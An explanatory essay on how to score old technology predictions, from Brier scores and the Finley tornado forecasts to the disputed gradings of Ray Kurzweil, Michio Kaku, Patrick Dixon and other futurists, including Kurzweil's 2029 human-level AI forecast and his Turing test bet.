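# The forecasting record of technology futurists, consultants and domain experts

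## How can an old prediction be scored fairly?

Technology forecasting means stating in advance what machines and methods people will have, and by when. Governments and companies pay for such forecasts, and readers buy them as books. Many predictions from the 1960s onward named a year that has now passed, so readers can check them against what happened. The results help in judging current forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, because most of the forecasters belong to groups that have made dated predictions before. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

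Those groups state their predictions in different forms. Futurists, writers or speakers known mainly for broad predictions for a general audience, tend to describe how people will live by a certain year, such as 2020. Consultants sell forecasts to businesses and usually predict a market's size, such as $50 billion a year by 2030. Domain experts work or publish in the field they forecast. Their predictions often reach the public through surveys, in which a researcher asks a few hundred of them when something will happen and reports the middle answer. Superforecasters are generalists who scored near the top of past forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for precisely worded questions and the organisers later score them. They state a probability, such as a 15% chance that something will happen by the end of 2027. The name first referred to the best 2% in a tournament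 that US intelligence funded.

### What makes a prediction scorable

A grader needs a date, an event that clearly either happened or did not, and a rule for settling doubtful cases. Settling a question by rules written beforehand is called "resolving" it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy of what can be learned from forecasts of ten years or more, gives examples of both clear and vague forecasts. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and anyone can look up the actual figure. A 1964 forecast said "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate they had to be. Another from 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or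 billions of people.

Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. One forecast from 1967 was that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and older by 2000. Graders later found two sources for the actual figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

Even people who bet money on a question can leave its terms unclear. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. According to *types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. Naming the arbiter at the start works better. The forecasting website Metaculus did so for a question on whether certain low-energy nuclear reaction devices (roughly,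 cold fusion) would prove effective before 2019. Two named people would decide, and three named physicists would vote if the two disagreed. However, forecasters must then predict the judges' decisions as well as how the devices will perform. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a question's title should also match its resolution conditions, since many people read only the title.

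### From hit rates to Brier scores

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of a forecaster's predictions that a grader judges correct. It can mislead badly, as Murphy (1996) shows in *The Finley Affair*. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were right. But only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were correct, and he missed 23 other tornadoes. In 1884, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

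Gilbert subtracted the hits Finley could have expected by chance. Tornadoes came on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts made at random would have hit about 1.8 of them, which leaves Finley about 26 hits beyond chance. Gilbert divided this by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast, observed or both (123), less the same 1.8, and got 0.22, where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, working from the same four numbers, took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (28 of 51), subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), and got 0.52. Both calculations are correct, but they give different scores because false alarms lower Gilbert's measure a lot and Peirce's very little when there are so many quiet occasions.

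Finley's forecasts were yes or no. The usual measure for forecasts given as probabilities comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by the US Weather Bureau meteorologist Brier. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

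Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast whether a new kind of battery will reach the shops by a certain date. Anna says 10% and Ben says 70%. The battery arrives. Anna scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing. Had the battery not arrived, Anna would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.49, so a single question says little about which of them is the better forecaster. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2. The version in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* is the modern one and gives half his figure.)

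The error is squared so that forecasters can expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 if they say so, and a worse score of 0.30 if they say 100% to sound impressive. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper", and Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives it as the most important reason for using Brier's.

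Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of all the events given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found clear overconfidence, since rain came only half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. But a well-calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but provides no new information.

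A score therefore has to be compared with something, such as the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. In Brier's worked example, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19, cutting the error by a little over half. For events that happen one time in twenty, always saying 5% gives an average score of 0.0475, which looks excellent next to 0.25 but takes no skill. This is why training slides from NOAA, the US weather agency, warn against comparing Brier scores across different samples.

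An old prediction can also be compared with a simple baseline, a mechanical forecast that things stay as they are or that the current trend continues. This can be hard to beat. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, as Cato Unbound summarises it, the average expert did slightly worse than this kind of extrapolation. Where a betting market exists, the baseline is a copy of its price, which is even harder to beat. In *the copier line*, none of the 527 entrants to ForecastBench, a contest that scores AI systems and people on forecasting questions, beat the copied price once the analysis allowed for the number of tests.

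A group's combined forecast can score better than its members' own forecasts. An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, often by taking the median. If Anna and Ben average their answers, they get 40%, which scores 0.36, better than the 0.45 average of their separate scores. Under squared scoring, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and reports that it often beats every individual, provided the whole group isn't biased in the same direction.

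### What distorts a score

Few old predictions include probabilities, so graders mostly use hit rates, which are easy to distort. Vague wording distorts them most, because a reader who knows the outcome will choose whatever meaning fits it. When the software engineer Dan Luu graded a group of well-known futurists in 2022, he declined to score any statement that something "may" happen, because such a statement is true whether or not the thing happens.

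A score can also mislead because nobody counts the misses. Luu gives the example of a person who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right. The 20 successes are enough to fill a publicity page, but the hit rate is 4%. Only a grader who checks the full list, or at least a whole chapter chosen without reading it first, will see how low the rate is.

Forecasters tend to score their own predictions generously. Luu cites one futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10, while most readers on the forum Hacker News gave him 0 or, at a stretch, 1. But the programmer Steve Yegge scored his own 2004 predictions lower than Luu did. Luu suspects that scoring oneself harshly is part of what makes a good forecaster. That seems plausible, though he chose his accurate forecasters partly from memory, which he admits could bias the sample.

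Predictions in several parts raise a different problem. "By 2010 most homes will have a robot that cooks and cleans, and restaurants will close" is false if restaurants stay open, even if most homes have the robot. Five independent parts that each have an 80% chance will all come true only about a third of the time, so requiring every part to be true penalizes detailed predictions, while giving credit for any true part favors them. Reasons can count as parts too. Some of the futurists' predictions came true in a different way from the one they had described, and on the strictest reading Luu would mark those wrong as well.

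Easy predictions raise a hit rate. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 public bets out of 23. This excellent record owes much to his choice of opponents, since he waits for someone with an extreme opinion and bets against it. The record still deserves respect, because he states his terms precisely and risks real money. But as Luu observes, someone using this method can never predict a big change until it is nearly certain. Probability scores have the same problem when people choose their own questions, as Bo and colleagues (2017) explain in *An IRT forecasting model*. Statistical adjustment for difficulty helps, and ForecastBench relies on it, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that this adjustment is strained because the superforecasters there answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems now answer entirely different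 ones. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound.

A grader has to decide how to score a forecast that gets the event right but the year wrong. In 2008 Caplan wagered that every large member of the European Union would still belong to it when 2020 began, and Britain left about a month into that year. Any fixed deadline will produce cases like this, and allowing a few extra years only moves the deadline. It seems reasonable to allow more extra time for longer forecasts, since three years late is a small error on a thirty-year forecast and a large one on a four-year forecast.

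Rules about timing can also produce unfair scores. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study whose graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first come true. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years.

The last distortion is fame, because people remember a forecaster who called a crash. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. They derive the result from a formal model and find the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to every signal predict them often. If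 100 forecasters announce a crash every year, and 20 out of 100 careful ones see a given crash coming, 120 people can claim success afterwards, and 100 of them were wrong in every calm year. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the research from Fang's school, NYU Stern, warns that forecaster-of-the-year awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

### Two fair graders, one list

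Honest graders can disagree even when nobody uses these tricks. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 made eight predictions about her country's railways in 2010. Grader A takes each prediction as written, requires every part to have come true by 2010, and leaves out any that are too vague to be proved wrong. Grader B asks whether she had the right idea, allows five extra years, gives half marks for half-true predictions, and reads loose wording in its ordinary sense.

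| Prediction for 2010 | What happened | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More passengers than in 1990 | Yes | Right | Right |
| More ticket machines than ticket clerks | Yes, from 2004 | Right | Right |
| Driverless trains on the main line | Yes, in 2013 | Wrong | Right |
| Lifts and free internet at every station | Internet everywhere, lifts at most stations | Wrong | Half |
| Paper tickets may vanish | One ticket in twenty is still paper | Left out | Right |
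| Rail will matter far more in daily life | A fifth more journeys | Left out | Right |
| A tunnel between the two coasts | Never built | Wrong | Wrong |
| The last steam excursion will have run | Still running | Wrong | Wrong |

Grader A scores the predictions 2 out of 6, or 33%, and Grader B scores them 5.5 out of 8, or 69%. A third grader who follows A's rules but excludes the passenger forecast as too easy gets 1 out of 5, or 20%. All three graded honestly. An investor deciding when to buy shares in driverless trains should prefer A's figure, but a planner who only wants to know the direction of change could defend using B's.

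Real gradings also vary widely. Luu gave Yegge's nine predictions a score of 4.5 as written, and between 7 and 8 on the looser standard that people often apply to futurists. Published hit rates for the inventor Ray Kurzweil range from Luu's 7% to 86%. Comparisons between forecasters are therefore safer when one grader has scored them all under the same rules, and safer still when the forecasters answered the same questions.

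Graders may disagree about how many predictions a text contains. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a language model a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov that human graders at the consultancy Arb Research had already scored. Of the ten predictions he could match between the model's list and Arb's, seven got the same mark. An earlier model had been worse at identifying predictions. With the same article and settings, it found as few as 6 on one run and as many as 17 on another.

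## How accurate were Ray Kurzweil's predictions?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor whose companies made speech-recognition software and electronic keyboards. He became famous as a futurist through his books *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The 1999 book contains hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two of those years have passed, and graders have given him scores from 7% to 94%.

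### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his method the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he explains that he began collecting data on technology since most inventions fail because of bad timing, and he wanted to know what would be available by the time he finished a product. He found that what a dollar buys in an information technology grows exponentially, doubling at a steady rate. His main example is computing power, and he also cites wireless capacity and the cost of reading DNA.

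To make a forecast, Kurzweil picks a measure, such as calculations per second for $1,000, fits a curve to its past values, and assumes the curve will continue. He then estimates how much computing a given ability needs and finds the year when the curve reaches that amount.

Most of the argument depends on the curve continuing. Any single technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Kurzweil thinks each stall pushes researchers to find a replacement, as happened in the 1950s, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and transistors replaced them. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to follow the same curve since the 1890 US census. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years, describes only that fifth stage. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

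Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and that $4,000 would buy 20 quadrillion, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, in 2019. That is 5,000 times as much per dollar in ten years, or a doubling about every ten months. With a doubling every two years, the same growth would take until about 2034. He assumed the faster pace because he believes that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, which he calls double exponential growth.

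Luu found little support for this belief. By his account, Kurzweil got the upward bend by adding one data point from before silicon chips to the chip data. Engineers at the time already expected chip progress to slow, and university courses taught this. Kurzweil had looked at the shape of the curve without considering what produced it.

Kurzweil limits his law of accelerating returns to information technologies, and complains about critics who apply it to the number of blades on a razor. But he decides what counts as an information technology, and he includes medicine on the grounds that scientists can now read genes and test treatments on computers. Even if the law predicts a quantity accurately, he still has to guess what companies will make and what customers will want before he can predict that people will wear computers as jewellery.

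### Six gradings

Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he first counted 108 predictions and marked 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. In October 2010 he published a longer review covering 147 predictions, and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. The first two groups make up the 86% often quoted by his supporters, including Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him. IEEE Spectrum points out that the university's business, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, rests on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

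For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, sought an independent score by splitting the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asking volunteers to mark each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their marks, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, gave 30% and 57%. Luu counted only about 500 marks from the first group, or roughly three per statement.

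Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", and argued that even 30% accuracy was far better than chance. The comparison with chance is hard to check because nobody recorded what an ordinary reader in 1999 would have expected. One commenter remembered marking agreement and disagreement in the book's margins in high school, and notes of that kind could have served as a baseline.

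In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. Thirty-four people rated 105 statements, and 24 of them rated every one. About 12% of their ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false". Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were considerably less accurate than his ten-year ones.

Luu correctly objects that these percentages are shares of marks and don't show how many predictions were true. When he averaged the marks for each statement, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 came out as clearly "false". But his method is strict, since a statement that 29 assessors mark true and 5 mark false would not round to "true". Most of the statements fell between "true" and clearly "false", and a fair reader could call many of them half right.

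Luu did his own grading in 2022 using a different list, the Wikipedia one that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. The list included predictions for dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu took the wording literally, required every part of a prediction to be true and left out anything too vague to judge. He found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%, and says a more lenient reader might count 7 of 62. Several of the correct predictions were safe ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse.

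| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count, from IEEE Spectrum | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers, in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% |

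The first four rows cover the same book and target year. The number of predictions ranges from 108 to 172 depending on who counted them, and the score ranges from 94% to 30%.

### Three predictions, several marks

Kurzweil's predictions about privacy did well with most graders. For 2009 he wrote that privacy would be a primary political issue, that lawsuits would limit the spread of personal data, that government agencies could still access people's files, and that unbreakable encryption would be popular. He counted these as four predictions and marked all four correct. His prediction for 2019 combined much the same ideas in one statement. Armstrong's assessors gave it an average of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the second most accurate of the 105 predictions. Armstrong thought it was far from obvious in 1999, and that seems right.

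Luu marked the 2019 prediction wrong. On his list, the sentence about privacy followed a claim that public places and workplaces would be monitored everywhere and all actions recorded permanently. He judged that claim true of some public spaces in some countries but false as written. Kurzweil therefore gave the same idea four marks out of four, the assessors gave it almost full marks and Luu gave it none, although they largely agreed about the facts.

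Only Kurzweil rated his virtual reality predictions favorably. He predicted that by 2009 the most popular digital entertainment, after music, pictures and video, would be software that let people raft down virtual rivers or have "intimate encounters" with a film star. He marked this correct, citing the Nintendo Wii, motion simulators and Microsoft's Kinect, which did not go on sale until 2010. A reader who checked the prediction for Armstrong counted all computer games as virtual experiences but still marked it false, because no game offered encounters with a film star and few used virtual reality. Kurzweil also marked his prediction of fantasy worlds correct, citing a Super Mario game.

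Kurzweil predicted that a fully convincing tactile environment would be widely available in 2019. Every assessor marked that prediction false. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements. They marked all five false, and all five described virtual reality or simulated presence.

Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can change its score. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 drivers on long trips would let their cars steer themselves along intelligent roads, though local roads would mostly still be conventional. He counted this as one prediction and marked it wrong, "about ten years off". It appeared as two predictions in Armstrong's list, and one volunteer reported marking the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true. That volunteer's marks made the sentence half right, even though its forecast of a new technology had failed.

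Kurzweil also stretches definitions. He predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. The research firm he cites put the average at about 30 per home, so he added three dozen more for the car and marked his prediction essentially correct. His evidence that computers are commonly embedded in clothing includes a jacket that has no built-in computer, only 18 pockets for holding gadgets.

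The strict graders have their own bias. The same reader graded ten statements that Armstrong had chosen at random. Armstrong had judged five of them true to some extent, but the reader put the share at 10% to 20%, mainly because he required every part of a statement to be right. Armstrong replied that he had thought he was being too hard on Kurzweil. The volunteers' 24% to 42% seems the fairest summary for someone who wants to know what life in 2009 or 2019 would be like.

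### Life expectancy

Kurzweil's method failed at each step of one prediction. In a 2001 essay he wrote that life expectancy had grown by a few days per year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks per year in the nineteenth, and was now growing by "almost a half a year every year". He predicted that within ten years the gain would exceed a year every year, after which a person's remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink with age.

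Luu compared the half-year figure with the data. US life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year, and by about 0.1 in the longest-lived groups. The world figure was 0.3, but much of that came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long people can live at best.

How much the annual gain in life expectancy must grow to reach one year within a decade depends heavily on the starting figure. It must double if it starts at 0.5 years, but rise fivefold from 0.2 and tenfold from 0.1. On Kurzweil's path from 0.5 to 1, people would gain about seven years of life expectancy over the decade, compared with two years if the annual gain stayed at 0.2.

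Kurzweil's own later figures support the lower number. In 2010 he wrote that life expectancy had risen from 37 to almost 80 over the previous two hundred years, an average gain of about 0.2 years per year. He argued that past gains had come from accidental discoveries, and that medicine would now speed up because it had become an information technology. But he had no accelerating trend to extrapolate. Luu plotted life expectancy since 1950 and found a nearly straight line that was starting to flatten.

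In 2001, Kurzweil put the threshold ten years away. By 2016 he had moved it to around 2029. Hopewell reports in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (2026) that in June 2026 he thought ageing could become reversible within about a decade.

### Was he early, or right about software?

Kurzweil's defenders often argue that he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. Another version is that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. For his 1999 book, both versions imply that the real 2019 should look like the 2009 he predicted, because at half speed the twenty years from 1999 would bring only ten years of his predicted progress. The versions differ for later dates. The 2019 he predicted should arrive in 2029 if he is ten years early, and in 2039 if progress runs at half the speed he expects.

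Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions were too early. He predicted that a company on the US west coast, by which he meant Microsoft, would be worth a trillion dollars by 2009. He marked that prediction wrong in 2010, but by 2022 Microsoft was worth about two trillion. He also predicted a supercomputer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one for 2012.

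Other predictions do not fit either a ten-year delay or progress at half the predicted speed. Kurzweil expected cables to be disappearing and paralysed people to be walking with robotic legs by about 2010. In 2022, Luu found that cables were still nowhere near disappearing and that few paralysed people walked with robotic legs. Kurzweil's life-expectancy threshold is already at least fifteen years late. If it is reached on his latest date, a ten-year forecast will have taken 35 years.

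Waiting also improves the score of almost any list of this kind. Most of Kurzweil's predictions describe inventions, and inventions that arrive usually stay, so his score can rise every year without any skill on his part. Unrelated events sometimes raise it too. He predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019, which was false that year but seemed to become true in 2020 because of the pandemic. Armstrong expects that some predictions were right, some premature and some wrong, with no consistent delay, and the evidence so far supports him.

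There is better evidence that Kurzweil's software predictions were more accurate than his others. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that by 2020 several predictions about speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had recently come true, while chips made of carbon nanotubes still seemed far off. Kurzweil also predicted that neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, would be widely used by 2019. They were, and few people would have expected this in 1999. Luu marked the prediction wrong because it also included genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution and never became as widely used.

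This is an impression, since nobody has sorted all the predictions by subject and scored them. It also has exceptions, even in Kurzweil's own field. In 1982 he founded a company to build a typewriter that took dictation, which he expected by 1985, decades too early. If his software predictions are better, the law of accelerating returns explains little of that. As the commenter observed, nobody in 1999 could have extended a curve for the systems of the time to find when machine translation would become good. A more likely explanation is that Kurzweil knew the field from years of work on speech and language software.

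### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that AI will reach human level by 2029. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces it to 1999 and writes that Kurzweil tied it to technology capable of a trillion operations per second. That figure must be a mistake, because Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2009. He expected affordable hardware to match the brain in 2019 and the software to take another ten years.

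In 2002 Kurzweil bet against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor's prediction that by 2029 "no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test" (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002). In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, judges chat by text with hidden people and machines and try to tell them apart. The $20,000 bet was the first on Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers. Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a machine would have to communicate at least as competently as a person to pass.

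Turing left the details of his test open, so Kurzweil set out the terms in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or someone he names, Kapor or someone he names, and a third member the two sides choose together. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete against one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, 24 hours in total. Candidates may invent a life story.

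To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. For example, a computer ranked 3, 2 and 3 has a median rank of 3, which meets the ranking requirement if the people's median ranks are 4, 2 and 1.

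This test is demanding because even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be ranked by chance, and would meet the second condition in only somewhat more than half of trials. A session includes at least three trials, but the terms do not specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. He can call for an earlier session, with a computer of his choice, if he finds the money for it.

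Kurzweil has not so far lowered his standard for passing the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of a much easier contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and predicted a long period of dubious claims. He has been more lenient about the date. In a film he made, a machine fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would then win their bet, but says he would regard his own vision as "essentially correct", since Kapor's argument implied that it was wrong by centuries. Four years would be a small error over so long a period, but the same reasoning helped him reach his 86% accuracy figure.

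ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (September 2026) reports that Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity, when people merge with machine intelligence, by 2045. The economist John Quiggin is sceptical. His *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), which reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. That comparison doesn't fit Kurzweil's AI forecasts, because he has kept the singularity date fixed, though he has let his date for life expectancy slip. The singularity was forty years away when he published his 2005 book and is now nineteen years away.

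The 2045 date has a weaker basis than the 2029 one. Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year when new hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds no clear reason why the Singularity should require that much computing power, since the events he predicts for the early 2030s would already be profoundly disruptive. The calculation also counts only the hardware produced in a given period, although the conclusion depends on all the hardware in use.

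Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looks much better in late 2026 than most of his other predictions did when they came due. AI systems now hold long, fluent conversations and do many kinds of skilled work, so human-level AI within three years is a serious possibility, though many experts expect it later. Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus whether an AI would pass the test in the wager before 2030, and an undated copy of the page shows a probability of 85%.

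For Kurzweil to win the bet, however, a machine must pretend to be human for hours and hide its speed and knowledge. AI companies train their public models to be honest, and a commenter on the Manifold betting market *AGI When?* argued that nobody would ever train one to lie well enough. That seems too strong, because developers can easily retrain a model to play a character. Still, a system could do most human work by 2029 and lose Kurzweil the bet by being too obviously clever, so the wager is a poor measure of the forecast he cares about.

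If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, which he has held since 1999, but less for explaining how it would happen. In 2002 he expected researchers to get there by reverse-engineering the human brain, whereas today's systems came mainly from training very large neural networks on text. Even with the right date, the forecast would be a miss under Luu's strictest standard, which requires a prediction to be right about the cause as well.

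## Did other popular futurists do any better?

Two 2022 studies of other famous forecasters led to opposite conclusions. Luu graded well-known futurists and found that every one of them had a poor record. Arb Research graded three science fiction writers, and Holden Karnofsky concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that the results gave no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the work and believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity.

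### Eight names from a Wikipedia list

Luu wanted to know whether to trust forecasts that look 10 to 50 years ahead. Few people who make such forecasts today have a record to check, so he looked for older forecasters chosen by someone else and used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out six of the 14 names, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, most of whose predictions were too far in the future to grade. Of the other eight, only three made enough clear, dated predictions for him to calculate an accuracy rate: 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon.

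In *Visions* (1997), Kaku, an American physicist who presents science on radio and television, blamed earlier futurists for relying on their own narrow views and said that he had interviewed more than 150 scientists instead. Luu graded the book from the beginning to somewhere in the middle. He gave Kaku 3%, or 6% if one half-right prediction counts in full, which implies that he graded about 17 predictions. With so few, a slightly more lenient grader would get a very different percentage. Kaku expected that by 2020 people would speak to their appliances and the appliances would answer. Luu thought the direction was pretty good but marked the prediction wrong because Kaku implied that nearly everyone would do this. Other predictions were clearly wrong, such as that a microprocessor would cost a tenth of a cent by 2020.

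Dixon speaks to company executives about coming trends. Luu took 79 predictions from the introduction and first chapter of Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) and judged 8 correct. One of these was that people would use mobile phones in most of the places where they then used landlines. Dixon wrongly expected the internet to end income tax by 2020, because governments would be unable to trace payments, and speech recognition to make typing obsolete by 2008. Luu skimmed the remaining chapters and thought them no more accurate.

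Some of these marks look inconsistent. Dixon predicted that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, and Luu marked this right as written, although it happened much earlier. Dixon also predicted that thousands of amateurs would broadcast over the internet from garages and bedrooms to audiences of a few dozen or a few hundred. Luu marked this wrong because Dixon had drastically underestimated how many people would do it. Both changes went further than Dixon expected, and many readers would call the broadcasting prediction one of the best in the book.

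Luu gave no score to Alvin Toffler, whose *Future Shock* (1970) warned of the stress people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. Toffler asked readers to imagine "probably" before every "will", and he made few firm predictions. He predicted that within 25 to 50 years bureaucracies would give way to "adhocracies", organisations in which roles change constantly and nobody gives orders from the top. Large companies still had managers when that period ended in 2020. He also predicted that people would colonise the ocean "long before the arrival of A.D. 2000", citing a General Electric scientist who had kept a hamster alive underwater in a box that worked like a gill.

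Most of Toffler's argument rests on trends that he invited readers to extend into the future. He noted that the top speed of travel reached 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938 and 800 by 1958, and that astronauts soon afterwards circled the earth at 18,000. He also wrote that the economy was doubling every 15 years, so that a person of 70 would live among 32 times as many goods as at birth. Airliners today fly about as fast as they did in 1970. Luu writes that Toffler tended to pick out a trend as important just when it was about to stop.

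John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* (1982) was just as hard to grade. Naisbitt's firm had studied more than two million articles in local American newspapers over twelve years. He reasoned that because a newspaper has a fixed amount of space for news, the share each subject gets reveals what society cares about. His main theme, the move from an industrial society to an information society, has held up well. But no evidence could settle one of his more specific claims, that people would first apply new information technologies to old industrial tasks and only gradually find new uses for them. Luu found just one checkable prediction, that a home computer system in 2000 would cost about as much as a telephone, radio, recorder and television did when Naisbitt was writing, and marked it wrong after a quick search for prices.

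The last three futurists had very few predictions that had come due. The physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010. The designer Buckminster Fuller expected people to travel by radio, because he reasoned that atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. Luu found no correct predictions from O'Neill, Fuller or the writer Jacque Fresco.

Luu's sample can show that fame as a futurist is no sign of accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about thoughtful people in general, because bold and vague predictions help people become famous futurists. The two new percentages also come from parts of two books published within about a year of each other in the late 1990s, when expectations of computers were unusually high.

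### The forecasters who did well

To compare these results with those of accurate forecasters, Luu picked some from memory. Two of them, Yegge and Caplan, made predictions precise enough to score. Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, and Caplan won all 23 of his bets. The others were Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, whose internal memos became public through the legal case against the company. The memos include *Road Kill on the Information Highway* (1993) by Nathan Myhrvold and *The Internet Tidal Wave* (1995) by Bill Gates.

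The memos give no dates for their predictions, so Luu judged them by how closely the world they describe resembles the one that followed. By that loose standard he rated them level with Yegge, and found them more impressive because they attempted more. Microsoft's executives expected the web browser to become a platform for other software and to matter more than any operating system. They worked out how Microsoft could lose control of the internet as a result, and this happened much as they had feared.

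Luu thinks these people did well because they knew their field in detail and saw information that outsiders did not. He joined Google in 2013 and found that trends that had looked uncertain from outside were fairly obvious inside. Google's data showed by about 2010 that most applications would have to work on phones first, yet some start-ups still treated phones as an afterthought in 2016. In 2012, quite a few people at Google independently wanted the company to invest heavily in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

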